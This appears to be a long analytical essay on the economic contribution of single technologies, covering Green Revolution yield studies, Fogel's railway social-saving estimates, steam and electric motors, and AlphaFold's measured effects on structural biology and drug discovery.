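Gollin and colleagues estimate that new varieties added an average of about 1.3% a year to cereal yields and 0.9% a year to root crop yields. At those rates, yields by 2010 would have risen by about 80% for wheat, after 45 years of new varieties, and 26% for cassava, after 26 years. A country that grew equal amounts of each would have gained about 53%. Across all the countries in their study, they find an average gain of 44% between 1965 and 2010, assuming that farmers did not move land or labour between crops.

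Countries chose their crops in 1961 without anticipating IR8, so these differences in predicted gains work somewhat like an experiment. Countries that grew a lot of wheat, rice and maize had similar economic growth to the others before 1965, but their economies began to grow faster about ten years later. Higher yields let people leave farming for more productive work. Birth rates also fell, so a larger share of the population was of working age.

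Gollin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened in the developing world as a whole if the Green Revolution had come later or not at all.

| Change in 2010, compared with what happened | Ten years late | 25 years late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food crop yields | −15% | −33% | −49% |
| GDP per person | −17% | −36% | −51% |
| Population | +4% | +10% | +18% |

The 4% is 223 million people. A delay would have caused more infant deaths, but it would have increased the number of births by more. This makes it hard to express the Green Revolution's benefits as a number of lives saved, as people often try to do.

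### What the estimate says about delay

Gollin and colleagues found that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have cost 17% of GDP per person. This is more useful than the figure for a world with no Green Revolution, because somebody would eventually have bred better crops. As they stress, the realistic alternative was a late start. But they chose ten years as a plausible delay rather than estimating it, and they acknowledge that it could have been much longer.

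The cost is still large in 2010 because in their model the gains build up year after year, so a country that starts ten years late has ten years' less progress at the end. If the gains had levelled off by 1990, a late starter could have caught up by 2010. People would still have been poorer during the delay, but a comparison made in 2010 would have missed most of that loss.

The 17% figure is also imprecise. The usual margin of error on the income effect implies a range of very roughly 7% to 26%, and that range does not account for other causes of growth. Many of the countries that grew the most rice were in East Asia, where South Korea and others had an export boom after 1965 for reasons that had little to do with rice. Similar growth before 1965 does not rule out a different cause that began afterwards. Gollin and colleagues also find higher incomes among wheat and maize growers, so the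 export boom is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it.

The calculation also leaves out environmental damage, some health benefits and effects on world prices. Gollin, who worked on both studies, served on the panel that commissioned the earlier one and that assesses the work of the international research centres. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but independent confirmation would be welcome.

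With these reservations, the estimate is good evidence that waiting ten years for a very useful technology can be extremely expensive. It doesn't show whether such a delay is worthwhile, as Anthony Aguirre believes it is for AGI, because nobody feared that short wheat might cause a catastrophe.

### The critics

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone doubts that the Green Revolution gave India more food than it would otherwise have had. In The India Forum's *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint*, he argues that wheat production rose at the expense of other crops, while total food-grain production grew no faster than before. In an earlier commentary, which the campaign group GMWatch (2019) reposted, he wrote that growth in food-grain production slowed from 2.8% a year before the Green Revolution to 1.9% during it. The two accounts do not quite agree, perhaps because he compared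 different years. According to African Arguments' *New research further debunks legend of the Green Revolution*, Stone attributes the wheat boom mainly to the higher prices that the government began to pay for wheat.

Stone is right that wheat figures alone overstate the gain. But a constant growth rate does not show that the seeds made no difference. A country that is running out of new land to plough must raise yields faster to keep total production growing at the old rate, and Borlaug said that India had little land to spare. The higher prices don't rule out an effect of the seeds either, because although they gave farmers a reason to use more fertilizer, tall wheat would have fallen over if heavily fertilized.

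Stone's point about displaced crops also raises a problem for Gollin and colleagues. If farmers moved their best land and most of their fertilizer from lentils to wheat, wheat yields would rise relative to lentil yields even if the total harvest did not grow. But they also looked at all food crops together and found that total yields rose most in the countries they expected to gain most. This answers the objection well for developing countries on average, but it doesn't settle what happened in India.

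Stone also disputes that the new wheat saved India from famine. According to Janata Weekly's *Myths About the Green Revolution*, he sees no evidence that a famine was happening or about to happen in the mid-1960s. Ford School's *Borlaug Wheat and the Green Revolution* recounts that the American government said India was in famine during the drought of 1965, but India's agriculture minister called this "scaremongering". But Borlaug said in 1970 that widespread famine in southern Asia had seemed inevitable five years earlier.

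The seeds came too late to end the danger of famine, however serious it was. India imported 18,000 tons of them in 1966, which would have been enough to sow 180,000 hectares at 100 kilograms per hectare. That was little more than 1% of its wheat land, and the drought was over by the end of 1967. The new wheats may have made later famines less likely, but that is harder to test.

Other critics focus on who benefited. Borlaug wanted wheats that would yield well in many environments, a goal that the historian Marci Baranski calls wide adaptation. *Left Behind by the Green Revolution* (Saha 2023), a review of Baranski's book, reports her argument that this approach helped larger farmers at the expense of small ones and gave scientists an excuse to overlook how much farms differ. Evenson and Gollin argue that it is unreasonable to blame plant breeders for failing to make incomes more equal. This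 is partly fair, because breeders do not control land ownership or credit. But they choose which farms to breed for, and a variety that does best with plenty of water and fertilizer suits farmers who can afford both.

The new crops also changed what people ate. Borlaug noted that production of peas, beans and lentils had hardly increased, although they were an essential part of the diet in countries where people lived mainly on cereals. Breeders did not release high-yielding lentils until 1980 or chickpeas until 1984. By then, many Indian farmers had switched land to wheat. Cheaper grain reduced hunger, but a diet with more wheat and fewer lentils can leave people short of protein and iron even if they get enough calories.

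The damage to groundwater may last longest. The tube-wells that Borlaug counted as progress made large harvests possible in dry areas, but for decades farmers in Punjab have pumped water out faster than rain replaces it. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, argues that groundwater, farm chemicals and price policy mattered at least as much for yields as the seeds. If so, the seeds deserve less of both the credit and the blame.

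Mantell (2003) quotes Evenson and Gollin's reply that it is unclear how else poor countries could have fed so many more people with less harm to the environment. Gollin and colleagues add that higher yields reduced the land farmers needed, leaving more for forests and wildlife. These are good reasons to prefer the Green Revolution to none at all, but a weaker defence of how governments carried it out, because India could have raised wheat yields while charging farmers more for the electricity that runs their pumps.

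### Answers to the five questions

1. *What was narrow?* The short stem was a very narrow improvement. Much of the search was narrow too, since breeders made thousands of crosses and kept the best plants, and a program that predicted which crosses would do well could have saved them many seasons. But the search could only improve what the breeders' fields tested. Growing wheat at two stations produced insensitivity to day length without anyone asking for it, while nothing in those fields tested for falling water tables.

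2. *Who chose the problem and judged the results?* Foundations and governments chose it, partly to relieve hunger and partly because the United States feared that poor farmers in Asia and Latin America would turn to revolution. Breeders judged the plants first, but farmers had the last word, and in Africa they rejected many varieties that breeders had approved.

3. *How long were the lags?* For wheat, the invention lag was between ten and fifteen years, counting from Vogel's work in 1949. For IR8 it was four years from the cross. Faster thinking could have improved the choice of crosses, but the plants still had to grow. The diffusion lag was about five years in the best-watered parts of India and Pakistan, and several decades in much of Africa.

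4. *Which complements did it need?* It needed fertilizer, water, credit, guaranteed prices and local breeding. Short wheat without fertilizer would have brought much smaller gains, and some of the increase in harvests that people credit to synthetic nitrogen also depended on short wheat.

5. *What would have happened without it?* Probably a later and smaller Green Revolution. Breeders had already produced several short rices before IR8, and the University of the Philippines made a successful cross of its own at about the same time. Evenson and Gollin estimate that national programmes working without the international centres would have achieved about 60% of the actual gains. The short stem itself was already growing in Japan, so the world depended less on one brilliant idea than on institutions willing to spend decades adapting it.

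## Railways, steam and electric motors: measuring what one technology contributed

The technologies in the earlier cases all had large effects, but it isn't quite clear how much of this would have happened without them. Economic historians have studied that question most closely for railways. In the 1960s they began to estimate how much poorer the United States would have been without its railways, and they later made similar estimates for other countries and for steam engines. Many of the estimated losses are surprisingly small.

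### Fogel's social saving

In the mid-twentieth century, many historians thought that railways had made American economic growth possible. The economist Walt Rostow called them "decisive", according to Leunig's survey *Social Savings* (2010). Robert Fogel, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, objected that wide use does not prove a technology valuable. If railways had been slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, shippers would have sent everything by rail, but the country would have gained almost nothing.

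Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, therefore compared costs. He asked how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods between the same places by the next best means:

social saving = (cost per ton without railways − cost per ton with railways) × tons moved

Suppose a country's railways carry 10 million tons a year at $3 a ton, canals would cost $5 a ton, and national income is $1 billion. The social saving is $20 million, or 2% of national income. If the only alternative were wagons at $33 a ton, the saving would be $300 million, or 30%, even though the railways would be the same.

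American waterways were a good alternative to railways. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) lists Fogel's freight rates as 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. Water routes between the places in Fogel's sample were on average 70% longer than rail routes. At these rates, moving a ton 100 miles by rail cost 63 cents, compared with about 83 cents by the longer water route and more than $23 by wagon.

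Fogel began with farm produce moving between regions. He added costs that a simple comparison of freight rates would miss, such as $5.3 million to store six months' extra wheat and corn because the canals closed in winter. He also checked whether the canals had enough capacity. The Erie Canal carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and could have carried 10 million, but without railways it might have had to carry 13 million. The larger canal that New York State later built could have handled that much. Fogel's final estimate of the social saving was about 1% of national income. He calculated that losing this much would have delayed the economy's development by about three months.

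In a 1964 book, Fogel added local shipments and other freight. He found that even if people had moved all the same goods without railways, the extra cost would have been at most 4.7% of gross national product. At three months for each 1%, that is a delay of about fourteen months. His estimate excluded passengers. About 85% of the saving came from railways replacing wagons, because many farms were far from water.

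This figure includes some unrealistic wagon journeys. If a farmer's yearly wagon bill had exceeded the value of the crops, the farmer would have left the land, so a railway cannot be worth more to a farm each year than its crops. Fogel therefore made a second set of estimates in which farmers abandoned such land and companies built 37 more canals, totalling 5,000 miles. He planned the canals on topographical maps, checking the gradients as an engineer would. He concluded that, on either set of estimates, railways had not been indispensable to American growth.

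### How far the estimates can be trusted

Fogel intended the social saving as an upper limit, because people would have shipped less at higher prices. In the invented example, suppose a rise from $3 to $5 a ton had cut shipments from 10 million tons to 6 million. The country would have lost $2 on each ton still shipped and an average of about $1 a ton on the other 4 million, because some of those shipments were barely worth making even at $3. The total loss would have been about $16 million instead of $20 million. Leunig reports that allowing for a plausible response to price would have reduced Fogel's figure for farm produce by 28%.

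But the economist Albert Fishlow estimated about twice Fogel's total for the same country and year. Leunig considers both men excellent historians who made defensible assumptions, so the exact figures are not reliable. Estimates for other countries vary much more.

| Railways | Social saving as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| China, 1933 | 0.5% |
| Britain, 1865 (freight) | 4.1% |
| Russia, 1907 | 4.6% |
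| United States, 1890 (freight, Fogel) | 4.7% |
| Spain, 1912 | 11% |
| Mexico, 1910, and Brazil, 1913 | About 20% to 40% |

Leunig suggests that railways were worth more in Mexico and Brazil because those countries had few canals. This fits Fogel's estimate that American railways would have been worth more than a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative. Similarly, how much credit Haber and Bosch deserve depends on how well cyanamide could have replaced their ammonia. But China's low figure may mean only that it had built few railways.

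The economic historian Paul David raised a more basic objection in 1969. Cheap transport lets factories sell over a wider area, and larger factories may produce each item more cheaply. The social saving omits this gain, which David thought could make the true benefit ten times as large, though he named no industry where this had happened. Leunig offers the mail-order company Sears as an example. Its 1897 catalogue listed perhaps 40,000 products, and it could buy and store goods on that scale only because railways let it deliver them quickly and reliably all over the country, which canals could not do.

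### Market access and land values

It is hard to measure such gains by comparing places with and without railways. By 1890 there were railways almost everywhere, and a new line could affect business hundreds of miles away. In a 2016 study, Hornbeck and Dave Donaldson dealt with this by measuring each county's market access, meaning how cheaply it could trade with how many people. A simplified version of their formula is

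market access = sum over all other counties of (population × trade cost to the power of −θ)

A trade cost of 1.5 means transport adds 50% to the price of goods on arrival, and θ (theta) measures how sharply trade falls as trade costs rise. Suppose θ is 4 and the only other county has 100,000 people. If a railway cuts the trade cost from 1.5 to 1.2, market access rises from about 20,000 to 48,000. This can happen even if most of the new track is in other counties.

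Donaldson and Hornbeck then estimated how much land values rose when market access improved. Land cannot move, so if cheaper transport lets a farm earn more, buyers will pay more for the farm. In his lecture, Hornbeck puts the loss without railways at 3.2% of GDP, close to the 2.7% he takes from Fogel. That figure is lower than Fogel's upper limit partly because it allows for abandoned land. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not completely independent, because Donaldson and Hornbeck used Fogel's freight rates to find the cheapest routes.

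### Why the estimate for manufacturing is larger

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, dropped both methods' assumption that businesses were already producing as much as they should. In US manufacturing census returns, the average county's factories spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of goods they sold. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take this gap as a sign that factories produced too little, perhaps because they kept prices high or could not borrow enough to expand.

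Suppose a mill turns $80 of inputs into $100 of cloth, and a railway brings it enough new customers to double its output. The country gains another $20 even though the mill is no better at making cloth. The social saving leaves this gain out because it counts only the cost of transport. Land values don't reflect most of it either, because the $20 goes to the mill's owner rather than the landowner.

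Hornbeck and Rotemberg define a county's productivity as the value of its output minus the cost of its inputs. Between 1860 and 1880, manufacturing productivity grew 20% more in counties where market access rose by one standard deviation more. Almost all of this extra growth came from doing more business rather than from better techniques. The result holds when they control for railway building inside each county, so it does not just reflect companies laying track where business was already growing.

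They then used a model of the national economy to estimate productivity in 1890 without railways. With the same population, productivity would have been 5.5% lower. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for the direct cost of transport gives a total loss of 8.2%, about three times his estimate. If fewer people had moved to the United States, productivity would have been 27% lower. In that scenario, Fogel's extra canals would have only reduced the loss to 24%.

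In his lecture, Hornbeck compares the 27% loss with Fogel's 2.7%, but the two estimates treat population differently. Fogel kept it the same. To get 27%, Hornbeck and Rotemberg let it shrink until the remaining workers were as well off as they had been with railways. Much of the loss therefore comes from the country having fewer people, rather than poorer ones, and the missing workers would have produced something elsewhere. The fairer figure to compare with Fogel's is 8.2%.

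Even that figure depends on how much of the gap between the factories' sales and costs was a real surplus. If the census missed some costs, expansion brought a smaller gain. Leunig reports that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts considered a similar effect, from imperfect competition, and thought it might add 10% to estimates for Britain in the late 1990s, far less than tripling them. Still, Hornbeck and Rotemberg are right that the social saving is not a safe upper limit if some businesses were producing too little.

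### Steam's late contribution

The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated the social saving from steam engines in Britain in 1800. He found that it was about 0.2% of GDP, and that James Watt's improvements accounted for roughly half of it. Factories could still use water power, and few had a Watt engine. Leunig compares this with an estimate that toll roads were worth at least 1.65% of national income in 1815, about eight times as much.

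Crafts measured steam's contribution to growth through the nineteenth century, which an estimate for 1800 cannot show. He used growth accounting, the method economists have used to measure the effect of computers. In this method, a technology's contribution is the growth of its capital multiplied by the share of national income that this capital earns, plus the technology's gains in efficiency.

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, finds that steam added little to British growth before 1830. It achieved its potential only after 1850, with high-pressure engines, and its largest effect came about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Steam's contribution to annual growth was modest compared with that of computers and telecommunications, even when measured by growth accounting. This method usually gives higher figures than the social saving because it counts the whole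 return on the money invested in engines, although people would otherwise have invested that money in something else.

Steam also let manufacturers choose where to put their factories. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg note in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that water power was cheap and abundant in the United States, but available only where the landscape and climate were suitable. Steam engines helped factories move into cities, where they could find workers and customers more easily. An estimate that compares only the costs of steam and water power leaves out this benefit.

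### Rebuilding factories around electric motors

Electricity was slow to raise productivity too. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But David (1990) found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that they took roughly two more decades to reach half. He remarked that an observer in 1900 could have said of dynamos what Solow later said of computers, that they could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

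A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts connected to the machines by belts. Managers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, so they often built factories several storeys high around the engine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work organized as before.

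In the 1920s, more factories adopted unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without affecting the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that these changes mattered more than the energy saved, because they let factories produce more with the same workers and equipment.

Many owners had good reason to wait. *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $10,000 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost $7,000 a year to run and $4,000 a year to build and finance. The owner saves $1,000 a year by keeping the old factory. But someone who needs a new factory anyway, and would spend $4,000 a year on the building with either steam or electricity, saves $3,000 a year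 by choosing electricity. Motors therefore spread only as quickly as owners built new factories or wore out old ones, and a better motor would have sped this up only a little.

Changing the way people work can also produce large gains within a few years. Leunig calculates a social saving for Ford's production line, which helped cut the price of a Model T by $786, in 1916 dollars, between 1909 and 1916. Ford sold 577,036 of the cars in 1916, so the saving was $453 million, or about 1% of American GDP. Leunig thinks this figure is unusually reliable, but it is probably too high, because many of those buyers would not have bought a car at the old price. If sales had fallen in proportion to the price increase, the true gain would have been about half as large.

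### Inventions that came later

A common reply to Fogel is that the social saving compares costs in a single year and so misses the later inventions that a technology makes possible. Von Tunzelmann's 0.2% for steam in 1800, for example, excludes steam railways and steamships, which came from the steam engine but did not yet exist. Using that figure to decide whether steam was worth developing would have been a serious mistake.

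This is a strong objection to judging a technology by its early value, but it does not measure how much credit the technology deserves. Suppose a railway needs both engines and iron rails and brings a country $100 million a year. The country would lose the whole $100 million if it lacked either one. Both losses are correct, but they add up to $200 million, twice what the railway is worth. Synthetic nitrogen and short wheat raise the same problem, since each needed the other for much of its effect.

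Without railways, the alternatives might also have improved. Engineers had less reason to work on canals and roads once railways had taken much of their traffic. They would otherwise probably have built better boats, and might have developed motor vehicles sooner. Nobody can reliably estimate how much difference this would have made, so the social saving is most useful for the decades just after an invention, before too much else depends on it.

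### Answers to the five questions

1. *What was narrow?* The products were. Railways move people and goods along tracks, and steam engines and electric motors mostly turn shafts. Using them well was a much broader task, because factory owners had to change their buildings and the order of work. Estimates of what the machines were worth do not show how narrow the search for them was.

2. *Who chose the problem and judged the results?* Railway companies chose where to lay track, and factory owners decided when to install motors, both mainly with profit in mind. Profit was a poor guide to a railway's value. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railways returned 48% a year to society on the money invested in them, and that the companies received only 7% of that return. Fishlow found that the busy main lines produced only 8% of the social saving, because most of them followed routes that already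 had good water transport.

3. *How long were the lags?* Steam took about a century to go from Watt's engine to its largest effect on growth. Electric motors took about forty years from the first generating stations to the unit drive of the 1920s. Better engineering might have shortened the first lag, but the second depended largely on how long old factories lasted.

4. *Which complements did it need?* Steam needed high-pressure engines, and motors needed new factories. The railways' complements included mills that could produce more once they had customers. Canals were both a substitute and a complement, because they competed with railways on some routes and connected with them on others.

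5. *What would have happened without it?* If its population had stayed the same, the United States without railways would probably have been between 3% and 8% poorer in 1890. That is a large loss, but not enough to make railways indispensable. Mexico and Brazil might have lost several times as much. This weakens the claim that one specific technology can transform a whole civilization by itself, though specific technologies could still do so together. If each new technology raised income by 4%, eighteen of them would double it, but somebody would have to keep inventing them.

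## AlphaFold: a narrow AI system in biology

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its amino acids. Two of its makers at Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Ammonia and transistors show what a narrow product can do once people have invented it. AlphaFold tests the argument for narrow AI more directly because it does part of the scientific work itself.

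### The protein folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, so they know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

Finding a protein's shape by experiment is much harder. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and infer its shape from the pattern the scattered rays make. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have published about 130,000 different structures, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

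A computer cannot try every shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Checking ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

The version that biologists adopted, AlphaFold 2, narrows down the possibilities in five steps.

1. *Related sequences.* The program looks up similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 sits against a negatively charged one at position 85. A mutation that reverses one charge may spoil the protein unless another mutation reverses the other. If many species have both changes and few have only one, the two positions probably touch.

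2. *Distances between pairs.* A neural network called Evoformer builds up a table of evidence about how every pair of positions is related in space. A protein of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs. The distances must also be consistent: if A is 5 units from B and B is 6 units from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 units apart.

3. *A three-dimensional model.* A second network turns this evidence into positions for the atoms.

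4. *Repeated refinement.* The program feeds its results back in as new inputs. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of work on smell and taste receptors, describes three such rounds.

5. *A confidence score.* The program rates its confidence in the position of each amino acid from 0 to 100, so biologists can see which parts of the model to distrust.

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures without programmed rules of folding. During training, it predicted structures that researchers already knew from experiments, and an algorithm adjusted its networks to reduce the errors. According to Hill and Stein, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) found that AlphaFold 2 did nearly as well when it had no similar known structure to copy.

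### The 2020 contest and the public database

Since 1994, teams have tested their prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organizers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score is

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the experimental position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 75% of its amino acids within one ångström, 90% within two, 97% within four and 98% within eight scores 90. Assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to an experiment.

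Until 2016, the winning teams' average score rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. Many biologists were shocked, and John Moult, who founded the contest, said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) notes that experiments had until then covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. A year later the database held more than 200 million predicted structures.

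These predictions cannot always replace an experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones. In that comparison, roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a drug is attached.

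### What people had already supplied

Biologists had regarded protein folding as a central question for about half a century when DeepMind took it up. They had already divided the problem so that a program could work on one well-defined part of it, predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

Biologists had also collected AlphaFold's training data. They have deposited structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s, and since the 1990s they have had to do so before publishing. Determining 130,000 structures at $100,000 each would cost $13 billion. Rothman (2023) says in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold built on these decades of experiments and on earlier statistical methods.

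Finally, CASP provided a fair test. A team could find out within months whether a new idea worked, and outsiders had good reason to believe the result.

Few scientific problems come with a clear question, plenty of data and a quick, reliable score. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, a narrow system like AlphaFold 2 suits problems that hold back a field, have many possible solutions and have enough data for training. HIV vaccine development does not meet the data requirement, because researchers have so few successful immune responses to learn from. When BASF's ammonia reactors burst, the engineers did not have a clear question, and might well have asked for a program that predicted damage from the wrong gas.

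People can sometimes create the conditions for a system like AlphaFold. Alwin Mittasch had no archive of ammonia catalysts at BASF, so his team built one by running thousands of tests. Anyone who wants more systems like AlphaFold could pay for shared databases and blind contests in other fields. This is probably AlphaFold's most useful lesson for supporters of narrow AI, though they would need to choose the fields well.

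### What changed in biology

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) evaluated AlphaFold 2 for the Innovation Growth Lab. It traced citations to AlphaFold 2's main papers and compared researchers who built on the system with other structural biologists, matched on their earlier careers. Those who built on it submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate, but published only 2.5% more papers.

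Google DeepMind (2025) calls this evaluation independent. The company supported the work, but the lab kept control of the methods and conclusions. A more serious problem is that productive researchers may have adopted AlphaFold sooner, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge they cannot rule out.

Hill and Stein looked at the whole field and found that the number of experimental structures hardly changed after 2021. Both findings could be right. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 were associated with papers citing AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold had raised those teams' output by 45%, then without it they would have deposited about 14 structures, rather than 20.5, for every 100 actually deposited across the field. The field's total would then be only about 7% higher than without AlphaFold,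 which is easy to miss in the yearly figures.

AlphaFold had a clearer effect on which proteins people studied. Sun and colleagues found that the share of experimental work devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. Crystallographers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit their X-ray data. Before AlphaFold, fewer than half of projects on proteins with no similar known structure used this method. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points, because researchers could start from a prediction.

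To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein used the fact that AlphaFold added little information about proteins whose structures people already knew. They compared these with proteins that had no experimental structure:

relative increase = (growth factor for unsolved proteins ÷ growth factor for solved proteins) − 1

In data on about 547,000 proteins, papers on unsolved proteins increased relative to papers on solved ones after AlphaFold's release. The relative increase averaged 16% to 25%, depending on the counting method, and reached 35% to 40% by 2024. For example, if papers on solved proteins rise from 100 to 110 while papers on unsolved proteins rise from 10 to 13.2, the relative increase is 1.32 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or 20%.

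The 2024 figure looks too high to be AlphaFold's effect alone. If AlphaFold caused a 35% increase in papers on unsolved proteins, it was responsible for about a quarter of those papers in 2024, but Hill and Stein's citation figures imply that only 2% to 3% of them cited one of its main papers. Hill and Stein suggest that many users leave out the citation, but roughly nine in ten would have to do so to explain the gap. Sun and colleagues used a different set of papers and found a shift of about 22% towards genes without experimental structures by 2025, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size remains uncertain.

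Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug research. Through 2024, published tests of whether potential drugs bind to a protein had not moved towards proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. This result is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, but it fits the slow pace of drug development.

### Did AlphaFold save millions of researcher-years?

MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AlphaFold achieved, "in some ways", what would have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. Hassabis gave a larger figure, calling it "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", according to the University of Cambridge.

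Determining 200 million structures at five years each would take a billion years of work, but nobody would have done it all. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of working researchers at roughly ten million, so the work would have occupied all of them for a century. The calculation is like valuing a railway by the cost of sending all its freight by wagon, including goods that nobody would have sent at that price.

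The number of experiments people actually do gives a more realistic upper limit on the time AlphaFold saved. Hill and Stein count about 8,500 structures a year, after removing duplicates. If AlphaFold had replaced all of these experiments for five years, and each would have taken one person five years, it would have saved about 200,000 researcher-years. But it seems to have replaced very few, since the number of experiments did not fall.

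AlphaFold's predictions can be useful even when researchers would never have paid to obtain the same information by experiment. The biochemist Andrea Pauli was trying to find out how a zebrafish egg recognizes sperm. AlphaFold predicted a structure for Tmem81, a sperm protein with no known role in reproduction, which helped her team hypothesize that it joins two other proteins to recognize the egg. The team then confirmed this with experiments. AlphaFold's benefit was to suggest a good experiment, and counting the years needed to find Tmem81's structure would not measure that benefit.

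### From a structure to a medicine

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. The table follows Hill and Stein's account of how researchers develop a drug.

| Step | What researchers do | How much the protein's structure helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Find a protein that contributes to the disease | It suggests how the protein works, but cannot show that blocking it helps patients |
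| Finding a molecule | Test which molecules attach to the target, and improve the best | A great deal |
| Safety studies | Test the molecule in animals | Little |
| Clinical trials | Test safety and benefit in people | Little |

The development of HIV drugs shows how each step led to the next. Researchers first established that the virus needed an enzyme called protease to reproduce, so others worked out the enzyme's structure, which they published in 1989. Chemists then designed molecules to fit it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in 1995. Regulators hurried because of the AIDS epidemic, and the process took six years instead of the usual 10 to 15.

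If a drug takes 12 years to develop and finding the structure takes one of them, an instant prediction shortens the process by at most 8%. It saves no time if the structure was already known or if researchers worked on something else in the meantime. Better structures could also lead to better molecules, which might fail less often. But *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* (Hindustan Times) reports that most drugs that fail in trials attach well to their targets and fail because the target was the wrong one.

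Knowing a protein's shape does not show whether it is the right target. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that cancer researchers also need to know how cells modify the protein after making it, because this affects its activity. They then have to find a compound that disrupts the cancer without serious side effects. Amodei expects AI to help with these steps too, but as a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data.

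Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects a more moderate improvement. He thinks AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about 8 within a decade, and hopes it could raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8% to 12%. Companies would then need to test about 8 drugs in people for each one approved, instead of 12 or 13. These improvements would be a large gain for patients, but they depend on AI of every kind, not just systems like AlphaFold.

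### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with successors to AlphaFold. On 17 November 2026 the company announced that it had raised $5 billion, which it said would help move its first programmes "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It had not yet tested a drug in people. *Isomorphic Labs*, a profile of the company in The Pharma Letter, says that it expected to begin human testing by the end of 2026 and that nobody had independently replicated its claims about how much its newer models improve on AlphaFold 3.

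No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Some had failed in trials. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill due for an FDA decision in early 2027. Zasocitinib is weak evidence for AlphaFold, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations of molecules, and people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug.

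It is too early to call AlphaFold a failure in medicine. A drug project that began with the first public predictions in July 2021 would not reach approval until 2027, even if it moved as fast as saquinavir, which was developed exceptionally quickly. Still, the lack of approved drugs shows that solving a famous problem in biology does not necessarily bring new treatments within five years.

### GNoME and the missing test

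Google DeepMind also built GNoME, a system that predicts which combinations of atoms would form stable crystals. Jones mentions it alongside AlphaFold as potentially transformative for its field. In 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which it considered about 380,000 the most stable. Other laboratories had made 736 of the predicted structures, evidently without GNoME's help, so at least some of the predictions were right.

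The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They objected, for example, that many contained scarce radioactive elements, which few would want in a practical material.

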